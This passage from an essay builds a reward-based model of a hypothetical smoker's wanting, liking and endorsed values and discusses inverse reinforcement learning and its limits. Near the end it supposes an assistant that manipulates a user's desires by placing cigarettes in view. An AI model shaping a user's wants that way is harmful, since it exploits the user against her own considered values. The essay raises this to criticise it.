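The index $k$ runs over bodily, exploratory, social and goal rewards, with separate bodily entries for nicotine and for food and drink. For each kind, $r_k(a)$ is the immediate reward Maya has learned to expect, and $V_k(a)$ is the learned value of what follows. Kappa multiplies only the immediate reward. Each kind has its own discount factor $\gamma_k$ because people discount money much more slowly than food or water, as *Reward Bases* points out. Temporal-difference learning updates the stored values separately for each kind.

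The evidence for these parts varies a great deal:

| Part | Maya's numbers | Status | Derived in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily reward | Dinner 7.8, nicotine 2 | Well supported that need changes reward; exact formula disputed | Writing bodily needs as reward |
| Exploratory reward | Piano 3 | Disputed, since people sometimes follow novelty instead of progress | Adding rewards that are not bodily |
| Social reward | Call 5 | Disputed, since nobody has found the circuit | Adding rewards that are not bodily |
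| Goal reward | Cigarette −4, if she remembers her resolution | Well supported for brief laboratory goals; assumed for resolutions | Adding goals, moral convictions and cultural values |
| Learned value | Included in the numbers above | Well supported in outline; learning rule disputed | Choosing a rule for learning value |
| Kappa | 3 for nicotine when she is tense and sees the packet, otherwise 1 | Well supported in rodents; assumed in people | Separating wanting from liking |
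| Softmax | Sensitivity 0.5 | Assumed, because it is convenient | Turning values into choices |
| Weights and addition | 1 for every kind, except 0 for a forgotten goal | Assumed | *Reward Bases*, extended here to other motives |

The last row is the weakest, and everything else depends on it. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes that researchers often model curiosity by adding an internal reward to the external one, and cites evidence that highly overlapping brain circuits process the two. This is consistent with people adding the two rewards, though a circuit that followed the larger reward would show the same overlap. The simulations in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* give some reason to learn about each need separately, as this model does, but they don't show how people combine the results.

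### The evening, step by step

At seven o'clock Maya is hungry and tense, and the packet is on the table. Her friend's news has put the resolution out of her mind, so the goal reward has a weight of 0. The cigarette's pull is 3 × 2 = 6.

To turn the pulls into probabilities, the model multiplies each by 0.5, takes the exponential, and divides by the total. Dinner gives $e^{3.9} = 49.4$, the call 12.2, the piano 4.5 and the cigarette 20.1, for a total of 86.2. The chance that she eats first is 49.4 / 86.2, or 57%.

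| Situation | Dinner | Call | Piano | Cigarette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven o'clock: pull | 7.8 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Seven o'clock: probability | 57% | 14% | 5% | 23% |
| After dinner: pull | 0 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| After dinner: probability | 3% | 32% | 12% | 53% |
| After dinner, packet out of sight: pull | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| After dinner, packet out of sight: probability | 5% | 60% | 22% | 13% |

Dinner more than doubles the probability that her next choice is a cigarette, although the cigarette's pull hasn't changed. Before dinner it was competing with food, and now the strongest alternative is a phone call. Someone who saw her smoke mainly after meals might conclude that eating makes her crave nicotine. Eating may also have that effect on real smokers, but the model produces the pattern without it.

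The model can also estimate how much moving the packet before she gets home would help. With the packet on the table, the chance that she smokes either first or straight after dinner is 23% plus 53% of 57%, or 54%. If the packet is in a drawer from the start, the cigarette's pull is 2 all evening and the chance falls to 14%.

Remembering her resolution would have the same effect on her choices as hiding the packet in the drawer. With the packet on the table and the resolution at full weight, the cigarette's pull is 6 − 4 = 2, the same as when the packet is in the drawer. An observer with only a record of her choices couldn't tell whether she had remembered the resolution or hidden the packet. If she does both, the pull is −2 and she smokes after dinner 2% of the time.

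Softmax assumes that Maya considers every option, but in Byrnes's model she might not. If the packet is in view after dinner and she doesn't think of phoning, the call drops out of the calculation and the probability of smoking rises from 53% to 79%. If she thinks of phoning on half of the evenings when the packet is in view after dinner, she will smoke on about 66% of those evenings. A reminder to phone could therefore make her less likely to smoke even if it made the call no more attractive.

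In the table, Maya still has a 3% chance of eating a second meal after dinner, even though it is worth nothing to her. This happens because softmax never gives an option a probability of zero and depends only on the differences between the pulls. If "sit on the sofa" were added with a pull of 0, she would choose it 3% of the time too.

### Most wanted, most liked, most endorsed

The pulls predict what Maya will do, but her liking for each option and its endorsed value matter too. After dinner, with the packet in view, the three compare as follows:

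| | Wanting | Liking | Endorsed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 5 | 2 | **5** |
| Piano | 3 | **4** | 3 |
| Cigarette | **6** | 1 | −4 |

Maya most wants the cigarette, would most enjoy the piano, and most approves of the call. An observer who ranked her values by her choices on such evenings would put the cigarette first. Sotala deliberately focuses on liking, based on the preliminary conjecture that the values that truly matter to people are ones they enjoy. That would put the piano above the call. But phoning a friend in trouble is a fairly typical example of something people value more than they enjoy.

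Liking doesn't appear in the equation for choice. If it did, at full weight, the piano's chance of being chosen would be much higher than 12%. Liking can still affect Maya's choices indirectly, because she learns partly from pleasure. Zhang and colleagues designed kappa to change how strongly a cue attracts an animal without changing what the animal has learned or expects to enjoy. A high kappa can therefore lead Maya to reach for a cigarette even when she correctly predicts that she won't enjoy it much.

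Endorsed value affects Maya's choice only through the goal reward, and only when she remembers the goal. Even then, its effect may be weak. In a discussion of the essay *Approving reinforces low-effort behaviors*, one reader suggested that approving of an action reinforces it only mildly, while effort punishes it. Someone who approves of learning Swahili will give up if the studying is unpleasant enough, but approval can be enough when an action takes little effort. If so, Maya's approval might lead her to make the call, which only requires picking up the phone, more easily than to practise the piano for an hour. The model has no term for effort, and a builder would probably need to add one before trusting its numbers for the piano.

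### Where the parts clash

Several of these theories work well separately but give wrong results when combined. The most common mistake is to count one motive twice. Hunger could enter this model through the drive equation, the weight on food or kappa, since all three come from theories of why food is more attractive to a hungry animal. If hunger doubled both the weight and kappa, a dinner already worth 7.8 because Maya is hungry would be worth about 31. The model above uses only the drive equation for hunger and leaves the weight and kappa at 1.

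Endorsed value creates the same problem. Maya's endorsed value for the call is 5, and its pull is already 5. Adding her approval as a goal reward would give 10, although she has no further reason to phone. The goal reward should contain only what the other terms leave out. This is hard to judge if Byrnes is right about approval, because the resolution, the imagined disappointment of her friends and the wish for their good opinion may all be the same reward.

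The order of the operations also matters. If a builder adds up everything about the cigarette, including the resolution, and then multiplies by kappa, the result is 3 × (2 − 4) = −6, so being tense would make Maya less likely to smoke. Multiplying only the nicotine reward by kappa, and then adding the resolution, gives (3 × 2) − 4 = 2. Zhang and colleagues make kappa specific to each kind of reward, which rules out the first calculation. But they allow for some spillover between rewards, since some people addicted to cocaine also show heightened sexual behaviour.

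The numbers also come from theories with incompatible units. The drive equation measures shortages of energy, the learning-progress formula counts errors, and the social formula uses an invented scale for a friend's relief. If the builder measured energy and water in units half the size, every shortage would double and the reward for dinner would rise from 7.8 to 19.6. The model would then predict that Maya eats first more than 99% of the time, even though nothing about her had changed. The weight on bodily reward would have to fall to 0.4 to compensate. The weights are therefore partly exchange rates between units, and setting them all to 1 only makes the example easier to follow.

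The drive equation also conflicts with the weighted sum. *Reward Bases* suggests setting the weight on each need in proportion to the body's distance from its setpoint. If we scale this rule so that Maya's ordinary dinner is worth 7.8, a second dinner is worth 2.6, because she is still 2 units short of energy, compared with 6 before the first. Under the drive equation, the second dinner is worth 0. If she is very thirsty, the drive equation reduces the value of an ordinary dinner to 3.8, but the weighted sum leaves it at 7.8 because each need has its own term. As *Reward Bases* acknowledges, the drive equation explains why one need reduces the reward from satisfying another.

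A builder could keep the advantages of both by storing amounts instead of rewards. The oven timer would then predict 4 units of energy, and the drive equation would convert this into a reward based on the state of Maya's body when the timer rings. *Reward Bases* treats salt similarly, learning how much salt a cue predicts. But the model would then have to add up all the food in a plan before calculating the plan's reward, since two dinners aren't worth twice as much as one.

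Needs may interact in ways that neither rule includes. Yoshida and colleagues mention recent evidence that hunger alters social behaviour and even parenting, and call it a challenge to their theory. In the model above, Maya is less likely to phone when she is hungry (14%, compared with 32% when she isn't), but only because dinner competes with the call. She is still about 2.7 times as likely to phone as to play the piano. If hunger changed this ratio in real people, it would have to be directly changing the value of at least one of the two activities.

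The most serious clash is between rewards that have a setpoint and rewards that don't. Maya can get only a limited reward from relieving hunger, but she gets 3 for every hour in which she removes six errors from a piece. This causes little trouble if she chooses one step at a time, but a serious problem if she plans far ahead. In the homeostatic model, each hour spent at a drive of 11 reduces a planner's total reward by only $(1-\gamma) \times 11$, measured at the start of that hour. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per hour, that is 0.11. The factor $1-\gamma$ is harmless in a model with only bodily needs, because it multiplies every penalty equally. But when practising earns a reward of 3, it makes hunger almost irrelevant, and a patient Maya would keep playing until she was dangerously hungry.

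One remedy is to punish Maya for her current drive at every moment, instead of rewarding her when it falls. An hour at a drive of 11 would then carry a penalty of 11, and she would stop for dinner. Another remedy is to give the other motives setpoints too. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) simulates agents with two drives, one for energy and one for company. A hungry agent looks for food and a lonely one looks for others to touch, while signals modelled on the hormones cortisol and oxytocin can shift the setpoints. Setpoints make sense for company, since a person can have enough of it, but they fit sympathy less well. If a second friend rang Maya with bad news, the fact that the first call had gone well would hardly reduce her concern.

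### Scoring the model

The criteria that Sotala proposed for a model of human values, introduced in the opening section, apply to this model as well. Sotala also scored the concept-based model against the 2016 list, so the two can stand side by side:

| Criterion | Sotala's score for the concept-based model | The explicit model |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologically realistic | Based on research into emotion and morality, but omits unemotional reasoning | Partly: it has wanting and bodily need, but no habits, effort or loss aversion |
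| Individual differences | Yes, through different rewards | Yes, through different weights |
| Testable | Not yet specific enough | Yes, if the builder fixes the weights and kappa before the choice |
| Integrated with existing theories | Moderately | Well for neuroscience and reinforcement learning, poorly for culture |
| Any value a person might hold | Yes, since any concept can be a value | Only as a goal, with no account of where the goal came from |
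| Inner conflict | Partly: it has higher-order wishes but doesn't explain acting against them | Yes |
| Changing values | Yes | Partly: learned values change, but the weights have no rule for changing |
| New situations | Yes, by simulating the person in them | Poorly, except for familiar rewards in new amounts |

The explicit model is best at representing inner conflict, which a single reward function cannot represent. It can show Maya wanting a cigarette, expecting little pleasure from it and disapproving of it at the same time, and it predicts when each of these will influence what she does. It can also represent someone very different from Maya, such as a person who lacks the approval reward. A builder would set that part of the social reward to 0. Maya's call would then be worth 3 instead of 5, and after dinner she would be as likely to play the piano as to phone.

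The prediction that hiding the packet will reduce smoking after dinner from 53% to 13% is specific enough that evidence could disprove it, as long as the builder sets kappa in advance.

The model does worst on new situations because it has no concepts. Suppose Maya's friend asks her to send a voice message instead of phoning. The model has stored values for calls but none for voice messages, so it can't give the new option a pull until Maya has tried it or the builder has supplied a number. A person sees immediately that a voice message will also comfort the friend, though Maya won't hear the relief in the friend's voice. Sotala's map of concepts and Millidge's web of associations could both carry value over from the call to the message. Byrnes's predictors would do it by detecting that both thoughts involve a friend who feels better. To use any of these ideas, the builder would have to replace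 the table of stored values with a learned network that takes a description of the option as input, which would make it much harder to see which motive had produced a given number.

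## Fitting the model to a person and testing it

Suppose a builder records what Maya does after dinner on tense evenings, always with the packet on the table, and finds that she smokes on 53% of them. The combined model fits this rate with a nicotine reward of 2 and a kappa of 3, or with a reward of 6 and a kappa of 1, because both settings give the cigarette a pull of 6. Recording a thousand more such evenings wouldn't show which setting is right. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available data could single out one setting of a model.

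Hiding the packet separates the two settings, because kappa rises above 1 only when she can see it:

| Nicotine reward | Kappa with the packet in view | Smokes, packet on the table | Smokes, packet in a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 53% | 13% |
| 6 | 1 | 53% | 53% |

If Maya smoked on one of ten evenings with the packet in the drawer, that record would be about 64 times as probable with a nicotine reward of 2 as with a reward of 6.

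### What choices leave open

No experiment on her choices can resolve certain other ambiguities. For example, doubling all the rewards and halving the softmax sensitivity leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, also points this out. This ambiguity does little harm, because the rewards keep their order and proportions.

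The timing of rewards is a more serious problem. Maya's phone call brings her −1 at first and 4 later. An observer can attach any number $\Phi$, called a potential, to each situation and change the rewards to

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the situation she leaves and $s'$ the one she enters. Ignore discounting, and give "on the phone" a potential of 4. Picking up the phone is then worth 3 instead of −1, staying until her friend feels better is worth 0 instead of 4, and hanging up early is worth −4 instead of 0. Each complete course of action has the same total as before, so Maya would make the same choices. But in the original version she puts up with a painful conversation for the sake of her friend's relief, and in the altered one she enjoys picking up the phone and dreads putting it down.

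*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with a 2002 proof that this is essentially the only ambiguity left once the observer knows the discount factor and what each action leads to. Asking Maya how she feels in the first minute of the call would resolve it. Observing her in varied circumstances also helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if actions have different enough consequences between settings, the inferred rewards will carry over to new settings even when the observer hasn't fully identified those rewards.

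But an observer seldom knows all the circumstances. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when a record omits something that affected a person's choices, its effect can be mistaken for part of the person's reward. If Maya's phone was broken on half the evenings and nobody recorded it, she would seem to care less about her friend than she does.

### Separating rewards from errors

Hiding the packet shows that its presence matters, but two explanations remain. Nicotine may be worth 2 to Maya, and seeing the packet may distort her choice. Or smoking may be worth 6 to her when the packet is in view and 2 when it isn't, in which case she makes no mistake. Both explanations predict 53% and 13%.

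Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. They assume an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

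The usual remedy in science is to prefer the simplest explanation, and Sezener's formula does this by giving more weight to shorter programs. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it doesn't work here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- Everything is worth 0 to Maya, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless of reward.
- Whatever she does is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and she always picks the highest.
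- Whatever she does is worth −1, everything else is worth 0, and she always picks the lowest.

Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Maya's behaviour, and these three contain little more than that. A believable explanation has to include more, such as how strongly each kind of cue influences her. Reversing the sign of every reward in the believable explanation and changing "pick the highest" to "pick the lowest" gives another explanation of about the same length. In that version, Maya hates food and wants her friend to suffer, but fails every time she tries to act on these preferences.

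In the proof, the length of an explanation depends on the programming language, and the claim that believable explanations are longer is a conjecture. But the mirror image alone shows that an observer can't work out what someone wants by choosing the simplest explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't come from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is making a mistake. A theory of motivation provides several. If relief of hunger is rewarding, for example, the mirror image is wrong. Whether the packet's extra pull is an error is harder to decide, and the best evidence is measurements, separate from Maya's choices, of how much she likes the cigarette.

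### When the model of the person is wrong

Every model of a person's errors will itself contain errors. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that an arbitrarily small mistake in the model can produce a very large mistake in the inferred reward. The proof constructs a hypothetical person who differs slightly from the model at exactly the recorded actions. In a video game, this might be a player who often sets the thruster to 0.730 but hardly ever to 0.729 or 0.731. Real people are unlikely to behave like this.

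The good news requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward increases, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. If this holds for both the person and the model,

$$E\big[(\hat\theta - \theta^{*})^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^{*}$ is the true one, $D$ measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's, and $c$ is larger when choices are more sensitive to the reward. The expected squared error can therefore grow no faster than in proportion to $D$.

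Suppose the cigarette's true pull is 6, but a habit that the model omits raises Maya's smoking from 53% to 60% of evenings. An observer who knows the other values would infer a pull of 6.6. If the habit raised her smoking to 67%, the observer would infer 7.2, so doubling the habit's omitted effect doubles the error in the inferred pull.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of people who were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers' model gave better estimates of where the players were trying to land as it was made more like them. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the unknown reward in each experiment was a single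 number. Hong and colleagues also assumed that exactly one reward function fits best, which sets aside the ambiguities described above.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticised that assumption and the way Hong and colleagues measured error. A reward of 0.001 for smoking is very close to −0.001, but the first makes smoking worth doing and the second makes it worth avoiding. Skalse and Abate measured how differently two reward functions rank courses of action, on a scale from 0 (the same order) to 1. They proved that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what actions lead to, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, the point at which the two reward functions have almost nothing in common. Assuming the wrong softmax sensitivity does not cause this problem.

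This result comes from the potentials, which cancel out over a course of action when the discount factor is right. If the discount factor is off by 0.01 and a situation has a potential of 1,000, entering that situation leaves a spurious reward of 10, which is larger than any reward in Maya's evening.

This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, including ones with enormous potentials. A builder who allows only a few kinds of reward, each with a fixed formula, rules most of these out. Skalse and Abate suggest this restriction, but point out that the true reward function must still be among those allowed. The result is a good reason to measure Maya's patience separately instead of guessing it, and to distrust any inferred reward that changes greatly when the assumed discount factor changes slightly.

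Researchers have also tried to learn people's errors from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an attempt to learn the errors and the rewards in separate steps, which ran into significant practical difficulties. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumed that their behaviour stayed fixed over time. It studies people who are still learning, which is closer to Maya's situation because her stored values change with every dinner.

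A person may also overlook some of the options. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She goes to the restaurant because the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she doesn't realise that she can walk through it. In simulated mazes based on this idea, standard inverse reinforcement learning wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the person preferred the restaurant. A method that inferred the person's understanding of the maze along with the rewards correctly identified the preference for the bakery. Most of the 100 people who watched the same routes also identified it, and their judgements were much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's.

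Fitting Maya's model can lead to the same mistake. On evenings when the packet is in view, if she thinks of phoning only half the time, she will phone on 16% of those evenings and play the piano on 15%. An observer who assumed that she always considered both would infer that the call was worth 3.2 to her, barely more than the piano's 3, when its real value is 5.

### A procedure for fitting the model

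Before collecting any data, the builder should simulate a person whose parameters are known and check that the fitting method recovers them. If the simulated Maya always sees the packet, the method will find many combinations of nicotine reward and kappa that multiply to 6. With 30 evenings when the packet is in view and 30 when it is hidden, the method can estimate both. But even if every other value is known, the estimated nicotine reward will typically be wrong by about 1.1 and the pull by about 0.7, so kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 7. Two months of data are easily enough to rule out a nicotine reward of 6, but not to measure kappa precisely.

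The simulation can also help the builder decide what to change in the experiment. Each change should affect some parts of the model and leave others alone:

| Change | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Put the packet in a drawer | Nicotine's reward from kappa |
| Give Maya a nicotine patch | A need for nicotine from an after-dinner habit |
| Feed her at five o'clock | The reward from relieving hunger from a habit of cooking |
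| Remind her that she could phone | The value of the call from a failure to think of it |
| Remind her of her resolution | The resolution's strength from how often she remembers it |

Ratings and physiological measures provide information that choices can't. Maya could rate her tension before she sees the packet, which bears on kappa, her enjoyment during the cigarette, which bears on liking, and her approval the next morning, which bears on endorsed value. Physiological measures can check these ratings, but they need interpreting too. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of mice exploring an arena without explicit reward, and found that the estimates correlated with recorded dopamine. Since dopamine is more closely connected with wanting and prediction errors than with pleasure, the correlation supports the inferred motivation but doesn't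 show that the mice enjoyed exploring.

Fitting many people jointly partly makes up for having little data on each one. In a hierarchical model, each person has their own parameters, but the model also estimates how these vary across people and moves uncertain individual estimates towards the average. Suppose the estimate of nicotine reward from Maya's own evenings is 2, give or take 1.1, and other smokers average 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The combined estimate for her is about 2.5, give or take 0.7. This estimate is misleading if she doesn't resemble the other smokers, so the builder should check whether her later choices drift away from the group's.

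The last step is to predict choices held back from fitting. Holding back a whole condition, such as every evening with a nicotine patch, is better than holding back a random selection of evenings. The builder should also run the model by itself for many simulated evenings. A rule that Maya will do whatever she did yesterday may score well at predicting each next choice, but in a simulation it would have her do the same thing every evening.

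### Inferring rewards that change

Most inverse reinforcement learning looks for one fixed reward function, so it can't represent an animal switching between goals. Recent methods let the rewards change. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning lets them drift smoothly over time. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning lets them switch abruptly, but the chance of a switch depends only on the current goal. SWIRL also uses a short window of recent history. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces that window with a small neural network that learns how much of the past matters.

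The first test was whether the method could recover a known answer. A simulated agent tried to reach one corner of a grid, but each time it hit a barrier it became more frustrated and more likely to give up. The method's estimate of the agent's current goal tracked this hidden frustration. The method recovered the values behind giving up more accurately than a method with a single reward function did, but the single-reward method was slightly more accurate on the original goal.

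They then applied the method to ten thirsty mice that had spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. A mouse could get water at one location, at most once every 90 seconds. With three reward functions, the method found one that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance and one that produced exploration. Its average log-likelihood on held-back data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL and −0.87 for a single reward function. These correspond to typical probabilities of 52%, 48% and 42% for the mouse's actual next move.

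The improvement doesn't show that mice have three reward functions. With six, the score rose further, to −0.52, and Sheng and colleagues chose three partly because the results were easier to interpret and to compare with earlier work. A single drive equation could also produce the switching, since a mouse that has just drunk is less thirsty and has less reason to stay by the water. Measuring thirst directly and adding it to the model would test this. If the switches then disappeared, one reward function that depends on the state of the body would be enough to explain the behavior.

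### Centaur and its critics

A builder could also skip the theory and train a flexible model to predict behaviour. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on 160 psychological experiments written out as text. The data contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better:

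| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Theory-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice the person actually made, compared with 57% for the theory-based models. Centaur beat those models in all but one of the experiments.

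The comparison put the theory-based models at a disadvantage that is easy to miss. In the main test, Binz and colleagues gave each of these models one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adapt to each person because its input included that person's earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers normally fit theory-based models to each participant separately.

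Their main criticism is that Centaur predicts people better than it imitates them. In one test, one option paid off 80% of the time for 50 trials and then 20% of the time, while the other did the reverse. People switch to the better option within several trials. When Centaur had to continue from its own choices, it switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. It also failed to reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left, even though its training data included that task. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration and overall performance on the same task, so whether Centaur behaves like people depends partly on which features of behaviour one compares. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur was worse than a theory-based model both at predicting people's choices and at producing similar ones.

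Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur has no cognitive mechanism and so models behaviour without cognition. They argue that the same training could fit behaviour that no human shows, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. Binz and colleagues had tried to show that Centaur is specific to humans, and found that it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with 35%. They tested Centaur after training it on human data, so the result doesn't answer the objection that the same method could learn non-human behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) finds that Centaur reproduces the human mixture of habit and planning in the two-step task without any explicit planning mechanism.

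The lack of a mechanism is a practical problem for Maya. Centaur might predict that she will smoke tonight, but it has no separate numbers for nicotine's reward, kappa and her resolution. Its weakness at simulation may be temporary, since its base model dates from 2024 and much stronger models now exist.

### What a predictive ceiling can show

Flexible models are still useful for building a theory, because their scores show roughly how much of people's behaviour is predictable. Researchers call such a score a predictive ceiling. If a theory scores much worse, it is missing a pattern in the data.

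Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way on an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the choices. DeepSeek-R1's explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure that penalises both poor fit and extra parameters, where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations lowered the score to 71.7 and kept the model simple enough to understand.

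A model can reach the ceiling even if its rewards are wrong. When the packet is always on the table, models with nicotine rewards of 2 and 6 give identical probabilities for all four of Maya's options. If these probabilities are right, both models have an expected score of 1.05 per choice, and no model using the same information could do better. But their predictions for when the packet is in the drawer differ by 40 percentage points.

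The ceiling also depends on what the record contains. Adding heart monitor data, for example, might make Maya much more predictable. A better flexible model might find patterns that Centaur missed, so the ceiling isn't a strict limit.

### Using the body as a starting point

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, suggest that AI systems should model how people's feelings arise and the bodily states behind them. Behaviour depends on both beliefs and values, so observers can't recover either from behaviour alone. Knowing what feelings respond to would rule out many of the reward functions that fit the same behaviour equally well.

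Sennesh and Ramstead trace feelings back to taxis, an animal's movement towards or away from a stimulus. They propose starting with the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose nervous system researchers have fully mapped. Some of its sensory neurons respond to proportional changes, so a rise in an attractive chemical from 1 unit to 2 produces the same signal as a rise from 10 to 20. Other neurons track the state of the body and adjust how much each chemical matters. The worm can't connect cues with later events, so its movements reflect what it senses now, and an observer doesn't have to guess what it predicts.

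This is only a proposed model of a worm, and nobody has yet shown that it helps to infer a person's values. The idea should help with Maya's dinner, because the builder can measure her blood sugar and assume that relieving hunger is good, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann require. It helps less with feelings that share a bodily signal. Sennesh and Ramstead note that a person may interpret a racing heart as attraction or as the effect of exercise. The worm is convenient to model because it lacks the learned predictions that make up most of Maya's values, so a successful worm model would still leave the harder task of modeling those predictions.

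### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx proposes using the formula from the opening section to work out some of a person's values from others. If her friend's relief is worth 4 to Maya, and she thinks a voice message has a 75% chance of bringing it, the message is worth 3 to her before she has ever sent one. This would let the combined model value new options, which it can't do now. It would also make fitting easier, because calls, messages and visits would all provide evidence about the value of the friend's relief, and the builder wouldn't need a new reward for each.

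The builder can also work backwards from a means to the end it serves, but only if they know what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the tin contains it. Maya's message would also be worth 3 if her friend's relief were worth 6 and she thought the message had a 50% chance of bringing it about. The builder would have to ask her what she expects the message to do, or vary the chance and see how her choices change.

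The proposal works best for things that people want as a means to something else. It doesn't explain why seeing a packet would triple a smoker's desire for a cigarette, because seeing the packet doesn't make smoking more useful. It could partly explain her resolution to quit, since she wants to stay healthy and believes smoking is harmful. If she stopped believing that and still wanted to quit, the model's builder would have to find another reason or treat being a non-smoker as something she values for its own sake.

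## Deciding what an AI system may conclude from the model

Suppose Maya's model has been fitted perfectly, and an AI assistant knows every number in it. She has just finished dinner, she is tense, and her cigarettes are on the table. She asks the assistant what she should do with the next hour. The model predicts that she will probably smoke, that she would enjoy playing the piano most, and that on reflection she would approve most of phoning her friend. These predictions don't answer her question, because the model contains no rule for whether the assistant should go by what she is likely to do, what she would enjoy, or what she would approve of.

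### Wanting, liking and endorsed value as guides

Serving Maya's wanting leaves her in charge. An assistant that brings her whatever she reaches for doesn't have to judge her, and her choices are easier to observe than her pleasure or her considered opinions. But her wanting can change when nothing she cares about has changed. A cigarette ranks first among the things she wants when the packet is in view and last when it is in a drawer, so an assistant that served her wanting could change its own instructions by moving the packet. A tobacco company would have an obvious reason to build an assistant that moved it into view.

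Sotala tentatively favors liking, on the intuition that wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion the person would rather not have. *Values, Valence, and Alignment* offers some support by arguing that the good or bad feeling people get when they imagine an option lets them compare things that have little else in common. But that feeling is partly a forecast, and it may not match what they enjoy later.

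Peter Dayan's *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* makes liking a less obvious target. It treats the pleasure of getting something as a preliminary estimate of its long-run worth, which later information can cancel. Maya's enjoyment of a cigarette would then be rather poor evidence about whether smoking is good for her.

Endorsed value reflects Maya's friend, her health and her resolution. Its weakness is that people may lie about what they approve of, leave things out, or repeat standards others taught them. A person brought up to think of pleasure as shameful might endorse a life without music. The answer can also depend on when the assistant asks. In the morning Maya gives smoking −4, but after a terrible day she might sincerely say one cigarette would be fine.

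An assistant could combine the three. Nandi (2018), in *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning*, suggests estimating liking from facial expressions, wanting from choices and approval from what people say, and then choosing a rule for merging them. Nandi's example is Bob, who is on a diet but has a sweet tooth. Going by wanting alone, the best outcome is that he sees sugar and eats it. A rule that starts from the lowest of his three scores favours an outcome in which he never sees the sugar at all. Maya's numbers also give different answers under different rules:

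| Rule | Call | Piano | Cigarette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting alone | 5 | 3 | **6** |
| Sum of wanting, liking and endorsed value | **12** | 10 | 3 |
| Lowest of the three | 2 | **3** | −4 |

The sum also depends on arbitrary units. If Maya rated her pleasure on a scale with numbers three times as large, the piano would score higher than the call, 18 to 16.

Nandi also considers using approval as a veto, and notes that a conflict between the scores is a good reason to ask the person. Sotala proposes a related check, in which the assistant asks whether the person, given their values, would approve of what it is about to do. If Maya would object to having her brain rewired to make her easier to please, the assistant mustn't do it, however much she would enjoy the result. This kind of veto seems the safest use of endorsed value. The assistant wouldn't remind Maya where her cigarettes are,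 but it also wouldn't lock them away without asking, since she would probably disapprove of that too.

### Learning values or defining them

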